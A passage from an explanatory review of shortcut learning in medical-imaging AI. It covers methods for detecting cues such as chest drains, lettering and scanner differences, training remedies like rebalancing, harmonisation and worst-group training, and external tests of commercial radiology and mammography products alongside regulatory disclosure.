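| Pneumonia | 0.678 → 0.746 | 0.521 → 0.541 | 0.525 → 0.549 | 0.664 → 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 → 0.922 | 0.660 → 0.881 | not recorded | 0.784 → 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 → 0.854 | 0.617 → 0.606 | 0.565 → 0.578 | 0.841 → 0.833 |

The gains were largest on NIH and MIMIC-CXR films. On PadChest, most were between 0.01 and 0.03, apart from hernia, and the score for lung masses fell slightly. The gains may not all come from removing shortcuts, because RoentGen was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so the edited films gave the new model indirect access to another hospital's data.

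In a repeat of the editing test, adding one disease had much less effect on the retrained model's scores for other diseases. The model still predicted pneumonia too often on films with an added mass. It also tended to make the opposite error, underpredicting one disease when another was present, because each edited film in its training data had only one added disease.

### Probes at each layer

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a network's internal features. Early layers detect simple patterns such as edges and texture, and later layers combine them into larger shapes. When Boland and colleagues added artificial cues to images, they found signs of image-wide noise in early layers and signs of small squares in later ones.

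Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern with real cues in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and reports. They froze its image network, attached 17 linear probes at successive depths, and trained each probe to predict a disease. They measured a probe's confidence by how far its predicted probability was from 0.5.

For pneumothorax in the NIH films, confidence was low and stable until the thirteenth of 16 blocks. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with the disease and stayed below 0.25 for the others. Among patients without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with drains. The researchers consider this consistent with a local cue, like Boland's squares. But their measure doesn't show which way the probe leaned, since probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 both give a confidence of 0.2. The drains could have moved its predictions towards pneumothorax or away from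 it.

For pneumothorax in PadChest, confidence jumped at the third block, as one might expect for scanner noise. The researchers doubt this result because one manufacturer's test films included only four cases and also had an "R" in the corner. The disease's rarity may also have contributed, because a probe that gave every film a probability of 0.4%, the prevalence in the training data, would have a confidence of 0.496 without using any information about the scanner. For an enlarged heart, which was much more common, the curves showed no sign of a shortcut.

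Even a clearer pattern would not show that MedCLIP used the cue in its own predictions, because the researchers trained the probes on new data. Achara and colleagues found that a probe could identify sex almost as well from their balanced ResNet-50 (AUC 0.909) as from their most biased one (0.924), although the balanced network did much better for its worst-performing group. The gap was wider for InceptionV3, with AUCs of 0.758 for the balanced network and 0.877 for the most biased one, so the probe is sometimes informative.

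### An attention head that responds to corner text

In a vision transformer, attention heads determine how much each patch of the image contributes to the next layer. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined all 144 heads in one such network. On a film with lettering in the top left corner, one head gave 34.6% of its attention to a single patch there. An even split would have given each patch about 0.5%.

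In 123 of 200 films from the COVID-19 collection (62%), one attention head in the transformer gave the top left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre. The same head did so in 158 of 200 NIH films (79%), and two other transformers had similar heads.

When the researchers covered the corner with plain grey, the attention head attended to it more, which illustrates the problem with hiding patches. They then filled the corner with realistic texture and found that its contents had affected the head. Attention to the lungs rose by 52% on average in the 123 affected films and hardly changed in the others.

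But that doesn't show that the head affected a diagnosis. The network had been trained on everyday photographs and had no diagnostic task, so the head may respond to any small area of high contrast. The researchers then disabled the head in a related network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. This changed 4.9% of predictions on affected films and 5.2% on the others. Disabling two more heads raised the figures to 9.8% and 11.7%.

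Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that removing a few heads had no specific effect because other components carried the same information. This is possible, but one would also expect this result if the diagnosis didn't depend on the lettering. A more direct test would be to compare the diagnostic network's diagnoses on the films with and without the corner filled in.

### Sparse autoencoders and chest drains

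A probe can detect only the cue that someone trained it to detect. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's features as a much longer list, with only a few entries active for any input. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to something a person can name.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) converted the 768 numbers in the internal representation of RAD-DINO, a pretrained X-ray model, into 12,288 features, with 64 active at a time. They kept the 120 features that best separated films with a pneumothorax from those without. A language model then described what each feature highlighted and scored how likely it was to be a spurious cue.

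The language model gave high scores to features for chest drains, ECG leads, the edges of the image, and printed text such as "portable", although its instructions on what to look for did not mention drains. Nobody had to list these cues beforehand, but someone still has to check that the descriptions are right.

To test whether a classifier would rely on drains, the researchers trained a simple one on RAD-DINO's features from 1,152 CheXpert films, in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no one else did. Its accuracy in the worst-performing group was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Each group had only 25 test patients, so the gap is about six people. The comparison suggests that the first classifier relied on drains, but drains perfectly predicted pneumothorax in its training data, and even the balanced classifier performed poorly.

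### Finding a cue and proving its use

| Approach | Need to know the cue in advance? | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | Not to make the map, but usually to interpret it; OSCAR also needs labels for the cue | Weak, because maps can highlight markers that the model ignores |
| Edited images | Yes, to choose what to edit | Strong, if the edit changes nothing else |
| Internal features | Yes for most probes; no for sparse autoencoders | None unless researchers change the features and the output changes |

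The methods that least require a developer to suspect a particular shortcut in advance also give the weakest evidence that the model uses it, so it makes sense to combine them with methods that give stronger evidence. For example, a developer might use a sparse autoencoder and find signs that a model responds to the word "portable". The developer could then erase the word from a few hundred films, fill the gap with realistic texture, and see whether the diagnoses change.

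## Training experiments that try to remove shortcuts

After finding that a model relies on a shortcut, researchers have tried to train one that doesn't by changing the training images, how each image is prepared, or the loss function. A shortcut still helps on ordinary test data, so the better experiments also test the model on patients who don't fit the pattern in the training data.

### Choosing and balancing the training images

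Quality control can reveal a cue before training starts. Selby and colleagues built AutoQC, free software that standardises chest X-rays, summarises their properties and flags doubtful images for a radiologist to review. A developer could learn from the summary, for example, that most of the diseased patients had front-to-back films. AutoQC detected only 34% of poor-quality images, mainly because it missed scratches and dead pixels, but it detected all the rest when images with those faults were excluded.

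Rebalancing the training data can break the link between a cue and the disease. The developer drops or repeats images until the disease is equally common with and without the cue. Dropping images can discard much of the data. In the data of Compton and colleagues, 6.82% of 243,000 MIMIC-CXR images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.31% of 113,000 NIH images. To raise the NIH rate to 6.82%, a developer would keep all of the roughly 1,480 NIH pneumonia cases but only about 20,000 of the other images, losing four fifths of the collection. Repeating images avoids this loss but makes training longer, and a network may memorise the few patients whose images are repeated most often.

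### When a second hospital makes a model worse

Compton and colleagues found that adding a second hospital's images to the training set lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of their comparisons, even though training on more kinds of scanner should make a network depend less on any one of them. The extra images usually helped simply by making the training set larger. When the researchers kept its size fixed, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

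Adding a hospital's data did the most harm when that hospital had much less of the disease than the original one, because the hospital then strongly predicted the label. Harm was also more common for diseases that are hard to see, such as pneumonia. Predictions from a regression on the disease and the ratio of the two hospitals' prevalences had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes, so much of the variation remained unexplained.

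Some of the harm may arise simply because adding a hospital with little pneumonia lowers the prevalence in the combined data. The network then gives lower scores in general, and more diseased patients fall below the threshold. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 0.16, which suggests that many models missed most of the diseased patients at one of the hospitals. A separate threshold for each hospital might have recovered part of the loss.

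Compton and colleagues then balanced disease prevalence between the two hospitals by dropping images without the disease from the hospital where it was rarer. In the 47 comparisons where adding a second hospital's data had made the model worse, balancing improved the two-hospital model in 45, but only 33 of those models beat the one trained on a single hospital. Where the second hospital's data had helped, balancing made the model worse in 26 of 61 comparisons, probably because it removed training data. Balancing helped most when the prevalences were very different.

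Balancing can also leave some of the shortcut in place. Suppose a film looks hazy either because of pneumonia or because of one hospital's machine. Even if pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals, a hazy film from the second hospital is more likely to show pneumonia than one from the first. Once the network has detected haze, it can therefore still use the hospital to help predict pneumonia, even though the hospital alone doesn't predict the disease.

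### Changing the images

Cropping is the simplest way to remove a marker at the edge of an image, and the Adelaide hip-fracture model probably benefited from it. Cropping can't remove noise or contrast that affects the whole image, and some lettering is too close to the body to crop.

AutoQC therefore finds lettering and replaces it with matching texture. It removed all the lettering from 88.5% of test films, and another 8.9% had none. In 0.47%, it misidentified jewellery or metal on clothing as lettering and painted over part of the lung. Selby and colleagues also trained networks to recognise whether a film was taken from front to back or back to front. The network trained on untouched films was less accurate on films with the lettering removed, so it had been using the lettering. Networks trained without lettering performed well on films with and without it.

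A developer can also keep the object but make its position uninformative. Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, studied a model that marks where it is safe to cut during gallbladder surgery. Experienced surgeons keep their instruments in the safe zone, so a model could learn to mark the area around the instrument as safe, wherever a less experienced surgeon put it. The researchers pasted instruments into random places in the training images. The model's markings then agreed better between pairs of video frames that differed mainly in the instrument's position, by 4 percentage points on average and 9 in the least consistent cases. Surgeons also point the light where they are working, so the researchers brightened random areas. With this change, the share of the predicted danger zone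 that could switch to safe under different lighting fell from 5% to 1.5%. A model can be consistently wrong, so they also checked that its accuracy on labelled images had not fallen.

#### Harmonisation and stain correction

Harmonisation adjusts data from different scanners so that they look as though they came from one. ComBat, a common method for brain MRI, was first used to correct differences between batches of gene-activity tests, according to *Harmonization for Parkinson's Disease Multi-Dataset T1 MRI Morphometry Classification*. It usually works on measurements taken from a scan, such as the thickness of the cortex, and assumes that each site shifts and stretches them:

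measurement = expected value + site shift + (site stretch × individual difference).

The expected value depends on facts such as age and sex. Suppose a person's expected thickness is 2.50 mm, and the scanner adds 0.10 mm and exaggerates individual differences by 20%. A reading of 2.72 mm is 0.12 mm above what that scanner should give for an average person of the same age and sex. Dividing by 1.2 leaves a true difference of 0.10 mm, so the corrected thickness is 2.60 mm. ComBat estimates the shifts and stretches by pooling information across many measurements, which prevents extreme corrections at small sites. It still needs about 20 scans per scanner. *Early detection of Alzheimer's disease via multimodal MRI and machine learning* estimated the shifts and stretches from the training data only, then applied them to the test data, so the test patients did not influence the estimates.

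*Distributed Harmonization* reports that a logistic regression classifier was less accurate at identifying which of 18 sites a brain scan came from after harmonisation with ComBat. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because logistic regression relies mostly on differences in averages, which ComBat is designed to remove. A neural network might still identify the site from relationships between measurements.

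Stain correction serves a similar purpose for pathology slides. The software estimates a slide's colours, or the amount of each dye, and rescales them to match a reference slide. But the hospital was still easy to predict from corrected TCGA slides, because slides from different hospitals differ in more than colour.

### Changing the training objective

Adversarial training adds a second classifier that tries to identify the hospital from the network's internal features. Training adjusts this classifier to identify the hospital as well as it can, and adjusts the rest of the network to make that harder while still detecting the disease. The network therefore minimises

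loss = disease loss − λ × hospital loss,

where λ sets how much weight the hospital has. The same method can target sex, scanner or any other labelled cue.

With a mutual-information penalty, a network can keep information about the cue as long as it doesn't use that information for the diagnosis. The network splits its features into one part for the disease and another for the cue. A second network estimates the mutual information between the two parts, or how much one reveals about the other, and training reduces it.

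#### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group of patients counts for little. Worst-group training, or Group DRO, gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. After each batch of images, the weight *w* of group *g* changes to

*w*<sub>*g*</sub> exp(*ηℓ*<sub>*g*</sub>) / Σ *w*<sub>*h*</sub> exp(*ηℓ*<sub>*h*</sub>),

where *ℓ* is the group's loss, *η* is a small step size and the sum covers all the groups. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.3, a step size of 0.01 raises the first group's weight to 65% after 100 batches.

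In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) used this method to detect COVID-19 on CT scans from four hospitals. They measured the average F1 across hospitals, where F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct. One hospital had no COVID-19 cases in the validation data, so the highest possible score was 0.875. Plain worst-group training scored 0.817. Focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult scans from any hospital, scored 0.827. Worst-group training with a penalty to keep the weights from becoming too unequal scored 0.835.

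The two best scores differ by about three scans. The penalty's benefit is also doubtful, because in the paper's equations the penalty changes neither the group weights nor the network's training. Unless the code differs from the equations, the gain over plain worst-group training may be chance.

Using hospitals as the groups also doesn't stop a network from using the hospital as a cue. About 19% of the training scans from one hospital showed COVID-19, compared with 52% at the others, and a network that used this difference would have a lower loss at every hospital. Training penalises the shortcut only if diseased and healthy patients from each hospital are in separate groups, as they were in Compton and colleagues' tests.

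#### Training with organ masks

A developer who knows where the disease should appear can train the network to keep its heat maps there. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to distinguish heat maps from lung outlines, and trained the classifier to produce heat maps that the second network would classify as outlines. The heat maps became more concentrated on the lungs, and the F1 score rose (P = 0.012).

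This is weak evidence that the classifier stopped using shortcuts. The researchers tested it only on images from the same pooled COVID-19 collection. They also appear to have added altered copies of images from the smaller classes before dividing the data, so versions of the same image could have been in both the training and test sets. As with the heat maps in the pneumonia study, values over the lungs can still reflect a marker some distance away. The researchers caution that a focused map doesn't prove that a diagnosis is correct.

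### Detecting fluid around the lungs

In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) extended the mutual-information method to several cues at once. In one experiment, they trained networks to detect pleural effusion on 9,850 CheXpert films chosen so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis. They left the natural links with age and other lung diseases unchanged. In another, they trained networks to tell younger from older people on brain MRI, where the cues were sex and which of two national studies the scan came from.

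The table gives accuracy on data with the same correlation as in training, with it reversed, and with none.

| Task | Method | Same | Reversed | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | Baseline | 85.4% | 57.4% | 71.5% |
| Effusion | Rebalancing | 74.2% | 69.4% | 71.4% |
| Effusion | MIMM-X | 81.7% | 70.2% | 72.9% |
| Age group | Baseline | 96.3% | 27.2% | 70.2% |
| Age group | Rebalancing | 91.8% | 81.9% | 87.3% |
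| Age group | MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.8% | 82.6% |

The baseline for effusion lost 28 points when the correlation was reversed. Rebalancing lost 4.8 and MIMM-X 11.5, but both scored lower than the baseline on data like the training data. A successful repair should lower that score, because the shortcut raises it without detecting disease. Suppose a rule that used only sex was right for 90% of patients in such data and 10% once the correlation was reversed, while a model that used only the lungs was right for 72% in both cases. Replacing the rule with the model would lower the first score by 18 points, so a developer who chose by internal score would keep the rule.

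When sex did not predict effusion, the three methods were almost equally accurate. Rebalancing and MIMM-X mostly moved errors from patients who did not fit the link between sex and effusion to patients who did. That is still worth doing because the baseline systematically failed one group, but it did not make the models better at detecting effusion overall. MIMM-X's lead over rebalancing is also small enough to be due to chance.

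In the brain experiment, accuracy on uncorrelated data rose from 70.2% to 87.3% with rebalancing and to 82.6% with MIMM-X. Rebalancing increased the size of the training set by 224%. MIMM-X needed careful tuning. Without two components that balance the competing losses, its accuracy on that data was 53.5%, close to guessing.

### A benchmark of feature disentanglement

Disentanglement means separating the features for a disease from those for a cue. Müller and Berens compared several ways of doing this on three tasks. Networks had to tell low handwritten digits from high ones with line thickness as the cue, detect effusion on CheXpert films with sex as the cue, and detect drusen (deposits under the retina) on eye scans with an artificial filter as the cue. The cue matched the label in 95% of the training images.

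Besides adversarial training and mutual information, they tested two other penalties. Distance correlation measures whether patients who are far apart in one set of features are also far apart in the other, and it is zero only if the two sets are independent. Maximum mean discrepancy measures how much the distributions of the two sets differ. The table gives each method's AUC with the pattern reversed and its training time for the X-ray task.

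| Method | Digits | X-rays | Eye scans | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 |
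| Mutual information + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 23 |
| Mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 5 |
| Mean discrepancy + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 1 |

Müller and Berens rank distance correlation combined with rebalancing highest, along with mutual information. They prefer the combination because it is much faster, taking 3 minutes on the digits compared with 501 for mutual information alone. Given that scores varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between training runs, rebalancing alone did as well on the X-rays. It did clearly worse only on the eye scans.

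Although the network used the cue much less after rebalancing, its disease features still contained more information about the cue than with the other methods. On the X-ray task, a simple classifier could identify sex from these features with 67% accuracy after rebalancing, compared with 85% for the baseline, 54% for distance correlation with rebalancing and 52% for mutual information.

A penalty might need rebalancing because it works against accuracy in the biased data. If 95% of patients fit the pattern and both labels are evenly split, knowing a patient's sex removes 0.71 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the disease. Features that predict the disease perfectly and features that predict sex perfectly must then share at least that much information, which the penalty discourages. Rebalancing removes this conflict. This explanation fits the large improvement for distance correlation on X-rays,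 but not the good results for the mutual information penalty alone.

A more basic flaw of mean discrepancy is that if the two sets of features were identical copies, their distributions would match and the penalty would be zero, even though each set could be predicted exactly from the other. Müller and Berens instead suggest that the method is sensitive to how the features are distributed.

The benchmark's ranking may not hold for other data. None of its cues was a real hospital or scanner, and the correlation between cue and label was very strong. On the digits, the remedies made little difference until at least 85% of images with the cue had the matching label. In a much broader review of ways to adapt pretrained models, Phuntsho and colleagues found no consistent ranking across 473 studies with controlled comparisons.

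### Whether removing the cue removes the disease

The main objection to these methods is that the scanner and department can be clinically informative, so a model that ignores them loses useful information. Worse, a method that removes differences between scanners may also remove signs of the disease.

ComBat can remove part of a disease's effect even when the scanners are identical. Suppose a disease thins the cortex from 2.50 mm to 2.40 mm, and 80% of the people scanned at one site have it, compared with 20% at another site of the same size. The site averages are 2.42 mm and 2.48 mm. If ComBat treats this gap as a scanner effect and sets both averages to 2.45 mm, the difference between patients and healthy people across the two sites shrinks from 0.10 mm to 0.064 mm. Including the diagnosis when calculating each person's expected thickness would prevent this in training, but a new patient's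 diagnosis isn't known.

One reply is that doctors can use clinical information the hospital already has, such as the department and the priority of the order, without having the image model infer it. If these facts help, a developer can add them to the prediction explicitly, so that a doctor can see them and avoid counting them twice. The developer can also update that part of the prediction when the hospital moves a scanner.

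When a model becomes less accurate after researchers control for site, the lost accuracy may never have come from signs of disease. *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth* reports accuracies of up to 58% when the researchers balanced the data splits by age and sex, but close to chance when they tested on sites absent from the training data. They also tried ComBat to correct for site differences, and concluded that it was possible these brain measurements can't identify depression in individuals.

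Neither reply covers cases where the same features carry both kinds of information. In one brain MRI network, for example, removing site information also destroyed the network's ability to outline anatomy. Developers can check for this by testing the repaired model on diseased and healthy patients from the same scanner. If accuracy falls there too, the repair has removed useful information.

### Cues that nobody has named

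Most of these methods also need someone to name the cue and label it in every training image. Fay and colleagues acknowledge this limit for MIMM-X, which they tested with at most three cues. *Causal Representation Learning with Observational Grouping for CXR Classification* (2025) describes a method meant to learn features that don't vary with projection, sex or race, so it needs records of all three. Müller and Berens point out that removing one cue may also lead a network to rely on another.

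When labels for individual shortcuts are missing, the hospital's name can partly replace them. Most developers have it, and it reflects many cues at once, including markers, noise and compression that nobody has listed. Software such as AutoQC can label projection or lettering, though its networks may have shortcuts of their own. Organ masks don't require the developer to name a cue, and retraining on edited images, as Cooke and colleagues did, requires naming the diseases instead.

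These methods still miss cues that vary within a hospital and lie inside the organ, such as a chest drain across the lung. Someone has to look at the films and label those cues.

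## Evidence from products and clinical use

Most of the evidence so far concerns research models. For software that hospitals buy, three claims need separate evidence: that a product responds to a cue, that it performs worse at some hospitals or on some machines, and that a shortcut led to a patient being harmed. The best evidence that a product responds to a cue still comes from the marketed skin-lesion network, whose scores changed when researchers added ink or scale bars beside the same moles. Independent tests of radiology products have mostly compared performance across groups of ordinary images. These comparisons can reveal a difference in performance but seldom its cause.

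### Chest drains and a marketed pneumothorax detector

CXR-AID is a Fujifilm product that marks possible abnormalities on chest X-rays. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested it at a Tokyo hospital that had used it since April 2023. All the X-rays showed patients lying on their backs. The researchers counted each side of the chest separately and used CT scans taken within six hours to establish the diagnosis. The scans showed a pneumothorax on 114 sides and none on the other 340.

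The software detected 76 of the 114 pneumothoraces. Drains were present in 34 of the 76 it detected (45%) and 16 of the 38 it missed (42%, P = 0.89). It therefore found 68% of the pneumothoraces with a drain and 66% of those without. In Munich, by contrast, Rudolph and colleagues found that the research model CheXNet did much better on cases with drains.

This result is encouraging but not conclusive. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a true gap of 15 percentage points. Differences in size could also hide an effect, because the software found 97% of pneumothoraces wider than 35 mm but only 45% of smaller ones. If drains had already shrunk many of the treated pneumothoraces, a model that used the drain might still detect them no more often than untreated ones. The comparison also covers only sides of the chest with a pneumothorax, whereas a drain is most likely to mislead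 a model when the air has gone.

Patient position had a clearer effect. The software detected 7 of 15 pneumothoraces when the patient was rotated, compared with 69 of the other 99, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for size. Rotation changes how the chest looks, which could explain the difference without a shortcut.

### Bedside films and differences between hospitals

In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial products on 1,707 X-rays from a Turkish hospital. Of these, 1,378 were back-to-front (PA) films and 329 were portable front-to-back (AP) films. The researchers counted an abnormality as present only if it was visible on both a CT scan and the X-ray.

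| Measure | Product | PA films | Portable AP films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for effusion | A | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Sensitivity for effusion | B | 72.3% | 44.7% |
| Specificity for airspace disease | A | 94.8% | 82.1% |
| Specificity for airspace disease | B | 94.4% | 86.1% |

Product B missed more than half of the visible effusions on portable films. This serious drop is the opposite of what one would expect if the model treated a portable film as a sign of effusion, because it would then raise more alarms on those films, both correct and false. The lower specificity for airspace disease, a group that includes pneumonia and fluid in the lungs, does fit that pattern. It also fits the researchers' explanation that portable films have poorer image quality and positioning. Subgroup results alone can't separate the two explanations.

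The study could not disclose the products' names or versions, so a hospital can't tell from it whether its own software has this weakness.

Differences between hospitals are even harder to interpret. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested hChestXR on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Its sensitivity for effusion ranged from 69% to 91% and its specificity from 81% to 95%. The share of its effusion alarms that were correct varied far more, from 14% to 89%.

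Most of that last range probably reflects differences in the prevalence of effusion, which ranged from 4.3% at one hospital to 32.9% at another. If the product had its overall sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 87% everywhere, 23% of its alarms would be correct at the first hospital and 76% at the second. The hospitals also had different X-ray machines, and the researchers say they can't attribute the remaining variation to equipment, projection or patients with their study design.

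### Mammography software on two makes of machine

Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests, on breast screening, in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*. They used products from Lunit, Vara and Therapixel to score 7,790 examinations from 6,028 Swedish women with breast cancer and 38,509 from 27,422 women without it. To simulate a screening programme choosing the software's threshold using the wrong images, they set each threshold to match the cancer detection rate of two radiologists on images from one manufacturer's mammography machines, then applied it to images from the other's.

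| Threshold set on | Used on | Change in cancers detected | Change in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | GE | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |
| GE | Philips | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |

With a threshold set on Philips images, a programme with GE machines would detect only about 68 to 87 of every 100 cancers it would have detected with the right threshold, depending on which of the three products it used. This was a simulation on past examinations, so it did not affect anyone's care.

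All three products evidently tend to score Philips images higher. The women's age, breast density and cancer rates were similar across the sites, so the researchers did not think patient differences were the main reason. But the manufacturer is a shortcut only if the products learned to associate it with cancer, and the researchers had no information about that. The scores could also differ because the two manufacturers process images differently.

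Whatever its cause, the difference can distort a test. When the researchers combined images of cancers from Philips machines with images of healthy women from GE machines, the AUC of all three products rose, and the reverse combination lowered it. The joint pneumonia test had the same problem.

Matching the manufacturer may not be enough either. The products' performance differed significantly between two regions that both used GE machines, and the researchers suspected that differences in machine models and software versions were the cause.

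### A pulmonary-embolism model in Dresden

Models don't always score lower in external tests. In 2020 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) held a competition to detect pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung, on CT scans. In *External validation of a top-ranked model*, Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026) tested the second-placed entry, a research model rather than a product, on scans of 1,038 patients at a Dresden hospital, 511 of whom had an embolism.

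| Finding | AUC reported by the developer | AUC in Dresden |
|---|---|---|
| Any embolism | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Central embolism | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Right side | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Left side | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The model did better in Dresden on every finding the researchers could compare. This may be partly because they excluded scans with ambiguous reports, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. They also used thinner CT slices than the competition did, and cite a study in which another product did better on thin slices.

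The model's weakness was in detecting emboli confined to the smallest branches, called subsegmental emboli. It missed 45 of 72 such cases but none of the 136 central ones. The researchers suggest that this is partly because its developer had not trained it specifically to identify subsegmental emboli. They report an AUC of 0.48 for identifying these cases, but that figure understates the model's performance because it compares patients who had only subsegmental emboli with everyone else, including patients with larger emboli, who should score higher. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flagged 27 of the 72 patients with subsegmental emboli (38%) and 17 of the 527 with no recorded embolism (3%). Five of those 17 had an embolism that the original labelling had missed.

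The study showed neither an overall drop in performance nor a shortcut. Its closest evidence of a shortcut is a single false alarm in which the model flagged a chest drain as an embolus, according to a map made by hiding parts of the scan. The drain may have resembled an embolus, and one false alarm can't show that drains generally raise the model's scores. Both scanners came from the same manufacturer, so the results provide little evidence about other makes.

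### What public summaries disclose

A hospital that hasn't tested a product on its own images depends on what the manufacturer and regulator publish. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 2023, 531 of them for radiology.

| Information reported | Devices | Median, where reported |
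|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 323 (46.7%) | 300 |
| Locations of test sites | 127 (18.4%) | 4 sites |
| Assessment of bias | 60 (8.7%) | |

Japanese summaries have similar gaps. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* looked at 20 approved products and found that 16 gave only the number of cases in their stand-alone tests, with no breakdown by age, sex or ethnicity. One fuller summary, for a product that finds lung nodules on CT, gives results for four scanner manufacturers. Sensitivity was similar for all four, at 65% to 69%, but false alarms per patient ranged from 1.3 on Canon scanners to 2.9 on Siemens ones. The difference could come from either the scanners or the patients, but a buyer with Siemens scanners would want to know about it.

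Even a list of sites and scanners rarely lets a reader check for a shortcut, because the reader also needs to know how many diseased and healthy patients came from each. Suppose a summary reports an AUC of 0.90 on 300 patients from four hospitals, half of them diseased. If every hospital supplied equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, ranking patients by hospital would give an AUC of 0.5. If two referral hospitals supplied 120 of the 150 diseased patients and 40 of the 150 healthy ones, ranking patients by type of hospital would give 0.77. The reader couldn't tell these cases apart from the summary. Separate results for each hospital and scanner would help, as would the number of diseased and healthy patients from each in the training data.

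### What regulators ask for

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends what manufacturers should submit to market an AI device. It contains an example model card, a short standard description of a model, and an example public summary that includes a model card. A card that listed diseased and healthy patients by site and scanner would allow the calculation above. But the recommendations are non-binding, and the FDA still listed them as a draft in July 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

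Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act goes further, because it is law. It requires developers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and to examine the data for biases likely to affect health and safety. As of October 2026, these duties did not yet apply to AI in medical devices.

Portable films and chest drains are associated with illness even in representative data, so a developer could meet the requirement for such data and still train a model that relies on either cue. The duty to examine data for bias is more relevant to these shortcuts, provided that developers look at how images are acquired as well as at age, sex and ethnicity.

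### The record of patient harm

None of these studies documents a patient harmed by a shortcut, and none was designed to look for one. They ran software on stored images or reviewed its past results, without following what happened to the patients. For COVID-Net, it is unclear whether hospitals even used the software to make decisions about patients.

Harm is still plausible because doctors change their readings in response to software. When three trainee doctors in the Tokyo study saw CXR-AID's output, their sensitivity for pneumothorax rose from 46.8% to 57.3%. Doctors who accept the software's correct findings may also accept its errors.

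Incident reports would seldom show that a shortcut caused an error. A report might record that the software missed a pneumothorax, but software that doesn't use a shortcut misses some too. Suppose a model relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, and this lowers its sensitivity for untreated cases from 70% to 60%. Among 100 untreated patients, it then misses 40 instead of 30. No single report can show whether a patient was one of the extra ten. The doctor will usually have looked at the same X-ray, so the hospital may record the event as a human error. False alarms are even less likely to be reported if they lead only to another scan.

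An investigator who suspected a shortcut would have to edit the cue out of the original image and run it again through the same version of the software. That version may no longer be available, because manufacturers update their products. The alternative is to compare error rates in large groups of patients with and without the cue, which requires records of both the cue and the patients' outcomes. Such outcome data are scarce. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* is a census of devices cleared by the FDA up to December 2025.
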